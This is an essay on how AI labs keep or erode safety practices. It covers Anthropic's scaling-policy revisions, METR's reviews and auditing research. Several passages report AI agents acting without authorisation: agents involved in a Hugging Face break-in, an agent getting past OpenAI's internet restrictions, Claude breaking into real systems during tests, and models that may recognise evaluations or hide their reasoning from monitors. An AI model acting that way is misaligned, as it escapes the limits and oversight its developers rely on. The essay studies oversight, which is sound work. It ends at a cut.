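Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if the safeguards weren't ready, and to define the fourth level, ASL-4, before it had a model that needed the third. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

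A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The policy's three-month interval between evaluations had also created something like a capability trap, because it made teams choose frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The second version, of October 2024, therefore doubled the interval to six months.

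In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level ahead of time, saying that thresholds do not fall into neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Obsolete noted that the company had not fully defined ASL-4, and that the main list of changes omitted the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a rigorous process for changes, which need the board's approval.

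Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the hardest requirements in the second group. It will still delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. In return, it promised a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

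Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would not make the world safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to promise to pause while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but its evidence about thresholds was ambiguous and governments moved slowly. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as currently impossible.

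Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Doing so would have been decoupling, and Anthropic deserves some credit for making an embarrassing announcement instead.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives it that credit, but he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuking a critic who doubted that the policy was clear about when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. Mowshowitz concludes that there are now "no commitments,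 only statements of intent". In a second post, he adds that Anthropic promises to make good arguments for its decisions but decides for itself which arguments are good.

Anthropic could answer that it had always reserved the right to change the policy. Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the lower standard became the default, and Anthropic would go beyond it mainly if others did or if it was well ahead. This resembles the pattern Vaughan described among engineers, although Anthropic made each change in writing and explained the last one at length. OpenAI has had a similar exception in its framework since April 2025.

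Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. He meant that without a fixed limit, a company can keep persuading itself to accept a little more risk. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still worry that the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

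Later revisions partly addressed that worry. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In November the company announced a pause after all. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general releases, while Mathur describes the six-week delay to training. Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

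Mowshowitz had written in the spring that a long and costly pause would prove him wrong. The six-week delay is not very long, but Amodei calls it substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will still give up some speed for safety. It is weaker evidence of an institutionalised practice, because they chose to delay and could choose differently next time. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic wrote the higher standards it set for this model into its policy and applied them to the next one.

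### When a change of rule is justified

Some of these changes improved Anthropic's policy. A lab that still tested every three months with 2023 methods would keep its commitment but learn very little. So outsiders who return and find that a practice has changed should not assume it has eroded.

A lab that moves a threshold while a model is waiting for release has an obvious motive, however good its reasons. Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, days before it had to meet it. The company argued that people wanting help with weapons were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The argument is serious, but it would have been much more convincing six months earlier. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like erosion. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests after missing a deadline, but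 it missed by only three days, which gave it little to hide, and better tests twice a year are probably more useful than rushed ones four times a year.

A justified revision should also leave something in place that serves the old rule's purpose. The Risk Reports partly replace the pause, since Anthropic must use them to explain publicly why it is going ahead, but they don't replace the power to stop. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability, which would restore a little of that power. Anthropic has at least become better at showing what it changed. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section near the front on policy changes since the previous report, so readers no longer have to search for them in a marked-up copy.

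In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets itself the useful standard of not weakening a goal simply because it couldn't carry it out. In May 2026 it postponed part of a project on extreme security by four and a half months, explaining that the same people would do more good improving its ordinary security. It says it broadly finished the work by the new date, though with less attention to physical security than planned. This change in priorities seems reasonable.

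A harder case came in October, when Anthropic retired a goal of keeping its training in line with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. For that goal, it had checked samples of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and a later repeat found nothing either. In the same update, Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended.

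If the check duplicated other reviews, Anthropic was right to stop it and use the time elsewhere, and Repenning and Sterman would probably agree. But a check can also find nothing because it misses problems, and this one looked for problems that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic could have planted a few harmful examples in the data to see whether the check and the other reviews caught them. Its next models will learn from different data, so a check that was redundant in 2026 may no longer be redundant by 2028.

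A lab can avoid much of this argument by deciding, when it adopts a practice, what would justify ending it. For the suite of split-up questions, the lab might allow retirement once three filters in a row have blocked both the suite and 100 new attacks by people who have never seen the suite. The suite's owner would propose retiring it, and someone not responsible for a launch would approve the decision. The lab would then run the suite once more after the next major redesign of the filter, in case the old weakness had come back.

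## Checking that the change is real and still in place

When a lab lets its staff retire a test only under set conditions, somebody still has to check whether they met those conditions or simply stopped running the test. The lab may not know. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and it retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. So even an automatic safeguard needs somebody to check that it still covers what it should.

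### Paper changes and working ones

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, explains why decoupling happens. An organisation needs the approval of governments, customers and professional bodies, which expect it to have certain rules and departments. It adopts these to look competent and responsible. If the rules then get in the way of the work, staff keep them on paper and go on working as they think best. Meyer and Rowan noticed that such organisations also avoid inspecting themselves closely, because an inspection would expose the gap between the rules and the work. A school, for example, may check its teachers' certificates carefully but hardly ever watch them teach.

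Their article is theoretical, but later researchers measured some cases. James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied large American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Many bought few or none, especially where the chief executive had a lot of power over the board. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, added cases where staff follow a policy faithfully but it does not serve its purpose. A lab would be in this position if it ran its suite of split-up questions before every launch, but the attacks in it were two years old and real attackers no longer used them. Any of this can happen without anyone lying. For example, each engineer may believe that a colleague is looking after the suite.

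An assessor who comes back after a year can use documents, logs, staff interviews, and unannounced tests. Documents are the easiest for the lab to produce, so they are the weakest evidence. The release procedure and the owner's job description show what the lab decided, but not what happened next. A signed exception is more useful because it shows that somebody tried to launch without a pass and had to stop and explain.

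Written assurances can also be sincere but wrong, and asking how the lab knows takes an assessor little effort. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, since a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning. Anthropic replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

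Logs are harder to fake, because software writes them while people work. The simplest check is to compare the number of releases with the number of logged runs. If the lab released nine versions of a model and has seven runs of the suite on file, it needs to explain why at least two versions have no run. The assessor should then open a few runs of her own choosing, in case the suite crashed early and still recorded a pass.

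The set of logs may be incomplete too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing files for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, though a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

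An assessor can use interviews to learn what the files leave out. METR wanted to go through its 2025 checklist with employees who had not seen their employer's answers, so Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. This is a good design, but METR had managed only one interview when it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. People who are asked how a practice works tend to describe the procedure, so it is better to ask both the suite's owner and somebody on the launch team what they did the last time the suite failed.

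An unannounced test gives the most direct evidence of whether the practice works today. The assessor gets one senior person's permission, puts a weakened filter into a copy of the release system that no user can reach, and waits to see whether the suite detects it and whether anybody responds. Staff may feel tricked, so the lab should tell them beforehand that such tests happen, without giving dates. METR's *Updates* list tests of the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

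### A public register

Someone also has to keep track of what to check. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, keeps a public database of its recommendations. Each entry names the agency, describes what it has done and gives a status: open, open but partially addressed, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. The GAO sets the status itself after seeing evidence. It calculates its implementation rate four years after making a recommendation, because in its experience agencies seldom act on one that is still open by then. The rate has usually been about 75%, a little below the GAO's target of 80%.

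That figure shows that agencies act on most of what the GAO asks for, but an auditor could raise such a rate by asking for easier changes, and some agencies would have made the changes anyway. The GAO also normally stops following a recommendation after closing it, which is a bigger problem for safety practices. This works for one-time actions, such as publishing guidance or recovering an overpayment, but a test suite can lapse a month after an auditor marks it as implemented. A lab's register therefore needs a date for the next check and a status for practices that have stopped.

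Here is how a register might look eight months after the red team reported its nine-message attack on 1 March. The entries are invented.

| Recommendation | Owner | Status | Evidence | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the filter read the whole conversation | Filter engineer | Working, 20 March | 100 repeated attacks, no usable answer | Next redesign of the filter |
| Run the suite on every new version | Safeguards manager | Lapsed, 4 November | 7 runs on file for 9 versions | 4 December |
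| Block launches until the model passes | Executive in charge of releases | Partly done, 30 September | Software blocks the chatbot but not the coding agent | 15 December |
| Have outsiders write new attacks every month | Safeguards manager | Declined, 31 May | Written reason: cost, and staff write their own | Next budget round |

The outsiders should decide each item's status. If the lab disagrees, as OpenAI did with METR over one item on gpt-oss, both versions can go in the register. A lab has good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but it can publish the subject, status and dates without helping anyone repeat the attack.

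Four years is too long to wait before measuring the implementation rate at a lab that replaces its models every few months, so six and twelve months would be more sensible. Grouping recommendations by age, as the GAO does, also keeps recent ones from making the rate misleadingly low. For example, a lab that has implemented 15 of 20 recommendations from last year and 3 of 30 from last month has a combined rate of 36%, which makes it look negligent despite its decent record.

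### What a run of clean checks is worth

If the assessor picks 30 runs of the suite at random from the past year and finds that staff carried out all of them properly, the share of runs that staff skip or botch is probably below about 10%, but it may not be zero. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 60 clean checks, and lowering it to 1% takes 300.

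The rule assumes that she picked the runs at random, that one lapse does not make another more likely, and that she recognises every lapse she sees. The second assumption often fails, because a team that skips the suite in a busy week probably skips it all week. Thirty checks from a single quiet week would show very little about busy ones. If she recognises only 60% of lapses, the true rate could still be as high as about 16% after 30 clean checks.

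Major launches are too rare for this kind of sampling. If a lab has six in a year and the assessor checks them all, she knows whether there were any lapses that year. But six clean checks are weak evidence about future launches, because they are compatible with an underlying lapse rate as high as 39%. She would learn more by testing whether the release software blocks the launch of a model that has failed.

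The next thing to settle is how often to check. Let λ be the rate at which a working practice lapses, per year, and let *T* be the number of years between checks, each of which leads to a repair. The chance that the practice is still working *t* years after a check is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time that it works, and the rest is the share of time that it has lapsed:

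share of time lapsed = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

If λ is 0.2 a year, a practice has an 18% chance of lapsing within a year and lasts five years on average. The table shows results for this rate and a higher one.

| Lapse rate | Yearly checks | Quarterly checks | Monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 9.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 a year | 36.8% | 11.5% | 4.1% |

Nobody has measured λ, the rate at which changes lapse, at an AI lab. Goodman and Dean found that about a third of change programmes persisted after four or five years. If programmes lapse at a steady rate and nobody revives them, that implies a rate between 0.22 and 0.27 per year. A test that staff have to adapt for every new model could lapse much faster, so the second row covers that case.

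The formula assumes that λ stays constant, that nobody notices a lapse between checks, that every check catches any lapse, and that the lab repairs it at once. Slow repairs matter most. If each repair takes three months, a practice with yearly checks and a λ of 0.2 is lapsed about 13% of the time instead of 9.4%. An alarm that goes off whenever the suite fails to run could cut this to almost zero, at least for lapses that a computer can detect.

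Outsiders are unlikely to visit every quarter, but an internal audit team could do the quarterly checks and let the outsiders repeat some of them once a year. If the dates are fixed, staff can revive a lapsed practice the week before a check. Checking on a random day in each quarter prevents this. It makes the intervals uneven, but the share of time the practice is lapsed rises only from 2.5% to about 2.9%.

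### Checking the checkers

The calculations also assume an honest assessor, and a large experiment in India shows how badly that assumption can fail. The state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

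The researchers worked with 473 plants over two years and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

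The plants were assigned at random, so this is much stronger evidence than most research on auditing offers. It can't show which of the changes caused the results, since the researchers introduced them together. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant down. In a second experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists had the regulator inspect some plants about twice as often, and pollution hardly fell. Officials had already been visiting the plants they suspected most, and the additional visits mostly uncovered violations too small for the regulator to punish. A lab that only adds more checks might see similarly little improvement.

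Labs choose their own assessors, as the Gujarat factories did, and sometimes pay them. There are too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random, and each needs time to learn how a lab works. Repeat measurements would be easier to copy than random assignment. A second body could redo one in ten of the first body's checks, such as whether a filter still blocks a given attack or whether the logs contain a run for every release. Both bodies should get the same answer on these checks. Repeat checks would be harder to use on a judgement that some risk is "very low", because two honest assessors can disagree about that.

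### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on its models' risks, along with a longer assessment of its own. These are the best public record of an outsider repeatedly examining the same kind of evidence at the same lab.

The 2025 review covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might take on its own. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections before either side published, and the review went from 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft to 3 significant and 9 minor in the final version. METR considered the redactions fair, and it asked for and got a public summary of what some of the redacted passages contained. Anthropic checked the review for confidential material and changed nothing.

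METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, repeated an unresolved objection that Anthropic relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, although the model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR also criticised the evidence that the model was not yet capable enough to be dangerous, most of which came from a small survey of Anthropic's staff. In 2025 METR had recommended that Anthropic predict how each model would perform before testing it, and it now complained again about the lack of predictions that could turn out wrong.

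Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for that review, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften its objections. For instance, METR learned that an automated scan for bad incentives in the training tasks had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic manual check of those. Such details can satisfy a reviewer, but they did not appear in Anthropic's report, so its readers had to rely on METR's account of them.

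The staff survey came up again in May 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models could not yet automate research. METR raised concerns about the survey's design and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. In March, METR had also based some of its confidence on the weeks Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. Using such evidence is a reasonable way to judge a model that is already out, but it could not have helped anyone decide in February whether to release Opus 4.6.

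METR had the least access in October 2026, when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight because METR worked only from the internal version of that report. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its tiers of access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

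The assessment METR published on 5 November was far deeper. Four researchers spent about eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They used test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which had criticised Anthropic's survey in May, warned that its own results from staff were hard to interpret.

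The speed matters because Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August report, the company judged that it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

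Access to the private version of the August report mattered here because only that version showed how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI speedup was to a factor of two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in private, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. Both statements were defensible, but METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

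METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has since crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, if progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. But the uncertainty around each number is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy together and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. The August report also lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

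Outsiders can do little to resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, as far as it could without revealing the content. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. It saw far more of the company's data than in 2025, but could publish a smaller share of the evidence that had persuaded it.

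Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied for the company in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He also promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress and where the company stood against its policy.

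He makes a strong case for hiding the causes of the speed-up, but a weaker one for hiding how much METR's conclusion depends on each piece of evidence. METR says, though, that some of this is hard to describe without revealing secrets. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics were especially frustrated because they already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

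The table follows METR's main criticisms through the series. Anthropic keeps no public register of these criticisms, so the table draws on what METR and Anthropic have each published.

| METR's criticism or advice | When | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| The model may recognise tests, which weakens the evidence from them | October 2025, March 2026 | Anthropic's August 2026 report lists this among its limitations |
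| Anthropic should predict how models will perform | October 2025, March 2026 | Anthropic shared forecasts for future models with METR in autumn 2026, in private |
| It should document incidents better | October 2025 | Its July 2026 search missed an incident; a far larger search followed |
| It should test its monitors against known bad behaviour | October 2025 | The August 2026 report has a section on evaluating its monitoring |
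| A survey of staff is weak evidence about a model's abilities | March and May 2026 | METR got much more internal data in the autumn |
| The survey miscounts a missing answer | May 2026 | METR wrote an updated review on the expectation that Anthropic would correct it |
| The public report understates how fast research is speeding up | November 2026 | Anthropic promised its own analysis |

Anthropic acted fastest on objections to the text of a report, which it could resolve by rewriting a passage or adding a fact. The objection about test recognition has lasted longest, probably because nobody yet knows how to fix the problem. Anthropic candidly lists it as a limitation, but the tests are no more reliable than before. On the advice about predictions and monitors, the published record shows that Anthropic has moved in the right direction, but not that METR caused this or that Anthropic will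 do the same for its next report.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to check METR's November assessment without publishing Anthropic's secrets. A second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, could read the full 100 pages and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. During the same visit, it could check whether the theft protections and monitoring that Anthropic tied to its threshold are already working. If they are, it matters much less whether the true speed-up in July was 1.9 or 2.1.

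## Using publicity, contracts and law to hold a change in place

A second evaluator can check METR's work at Anthropic only if Anthropic lets it in. Journalists, customers, legislators and prosecutors can press a lab without its permission, and can keep doing so after every insider who cared about a practice has left. But a lab can also satisfy them with a written policy that changes nothing in daily work. Studies of face-analysis software, factories and police departments give some idea of when outside pressure changes daily work and when it produces only a policy.

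### Naming companies in public

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products hardly ever misclassified lighter-skinned men, but they misclassified darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time.

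*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test later in 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. The error rate for these women was 22.5% at Kairos and 31.4% at Amazon.

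Amazon and Kairos could have read the first audit and tested their own products, so their poor results suggest that companies respond mainly when an auditor names them. But nobody had measured those two before, so they may have been improving too. IBM, which the audit named, had results closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors used, and may have improved more on similar pictures than on faces in general.

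The new versions were fixes, but a company could retrain its software once and never again check how well it works for darker-skinned women. To tell whether the company's practices had changed, an auditor would have to look at what it tests before each release.

Publicity suited this problem because each company had one embarrassing number, anyone with an account could check it, and the fix was fairly clear. A red team can publish a similar number for a chatbot's filter, such as the share of split-up questions that get through, but not for a lab's training methods, because nobody sells access to those.

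### Promises and inspectors

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that accepts the offer is in effect promising to police itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which companies kept that promise, using records from 1993 to 2003 for industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act.

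Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The first two results may differ because an inspector who visits everyone puts a different kind of pressure on managers than an official who tells one manager to sign or face a fine. The threatened manager wants to avoid the fine, and she has done that as soon as she signs. A manager who volunteers probably believes in the change already, and the inspector gives her an argument to use with colleagues who don't. This explanation is plausible, but the factories chose whether to volunteer, so the study can't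 fully separate the effect of inspection from existing differences between companies that volunteer and those that don't.

AI labs have made many voluntary promises, but until recently they had no inspectors. The result about poor compliers also suggests that voluntary promises are least reliable when they come from labs that have already let several practices lapse, so those labs most need outside supervision.

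### What happened when the police monitors left

A 1994 law lets the US Department of Justice sue a police department that shows a pattern of misconduct. Cities usually settle by agreeing to reforms, such as stricter rules on force and a system for spotting officers who receive many complaints. An independent monitor then reports on their progress for years, often to a federal judge.

Joshua Chanin's *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (2015) looked at whether police reforms lasted after oversight ended in cities including Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati. Departments could make large changes under oversight, but they differed in how much they kept afterwards.

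The answer also depends on when researchers look. Pittsburgh's agreement, the first under the law, began in 1997, and a judge lifted most of it in 2002. Robert Davis and colleagues at the Vera Institute of Justice reported in 2005 that most of the reforms were still in place. The chief who had carried them out left the next year, and accounts of the department's later years are less favourable. In Washington, the city's auditor asked the former monitor, Michael Bromwich, to return eight years after his work ended. His 2016 review found that the department still limited the use of force but that its investigations had worsened.

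*The Washington Post* and the television programme *Frontline* collected figures on the use of force from ten police departments in 2015. Force increased during and after the agreements in five departments and stayed level or fell in the other five. Some of the increases may only mean that officers began to report force properly. None of this work had a comparison group good enough to show what would have happened without the agreements.

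Police departments had stronger outside pressure than any AI lab has had, since a judge could keep a city under supervision until it complied. Some still slipped back into old practices after their monitors left, so a lab will probably not do better after a few bad headlines. Bromwich's return suggests that an easy precaution is to arrange a check several years after everyone has declared the reform complete.

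### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 put far more pressure on OpenAI than any evaluator's report had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. A security alert led OpenAI to the problem on 19 July, and the company made its involvement public two days later (OpenAI, 2026).

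On 28 July METR proposed independent investigations after such incidents. It wanted outsiders to establish whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, though METR thought narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner.

The next day OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. The METR and Redwood researchers were allowed to answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part and what they did. Six of the seven resembled questions in METR's proposal, so having a written proposal ready evidently helped. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to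 their behaviour.

The terms did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. The researchers could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own staff too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The private version quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version.

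OpenAI was helpful within those limits. It supplied roughly 1,300 transcripts and free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the researchers' estimate. Nine of its own researchers answered questions in some depth. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. It may be a precedent for quick fact-finding, but OpenAI had excluded the questions that bear most directly on future practice.

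OpenAI stopped some risky work in July. On 18 August, eight days before the outside report appeared, it announced the monitoring rules and the two-week pause in training. It also started requiring stronger isolation for any code its models write, and separated risky work from the internet so that a single breach would not be enough to reach it. On 26 August it promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These rules directly address the failure in May, when people saw a warning but the right leaders never understood it.

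OpenAI says it made the August changes because of the incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. The outside researchers had shown OpenAI drafts by early August, so they may have influenced somebody in conversation. OpenAI says their assessment informed its own analysis, but it credits paid advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with helping to identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. METR and Redwood's clearest achievements were getting a fuller set of records from OpenAI and giving the public a second account.

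On 20 September, about a month after the reforms, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Outsiders could learn from the August announcement what OpenAI intended, but not whether the controls worked. Stopping the run was a good sign, but it came two months after a scandal, when a company is more willing to stop work than it would be after three quiet years.

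ITPro interprets OpenAI's 16 November announcement of its four outside assessors as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act, although OpenAI said only that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI, and notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's September promise, which followed Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic's example and OpenAI's commitments to the White House probably both mattered. METR's new assessment will again be less extensive than METR had proposed, which OpenAI concedes in a footnote reported by Mother Jones.

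The table lists what most likely prompted each change. The evidence is mostly OpenAI's own explanations and the timing of events, so it can't rule out private influence.

| Change at OpenAI | When | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in work that could run code or reach the internet | July | The incident |
| Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | August | The incident and Astra's abilities, with advice from CrowdStrike and others |
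| Clearer rules for escalating warnings | August | The incident, and OpenAI's discovery that it had missed early signs |
| Wider pause in work with tools | September | The new incident, and perhaps the discovery that agents had probed US government websites |
| Four outside assessors | November | Anthropic's example and the White House Accord |
| Monitoring and secure testing under a court order | Requested in November | California's attorney general |

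Press coverage isn't in the table because no single change can be clearly traced to it, but it must still have made the incident more damaging for OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit

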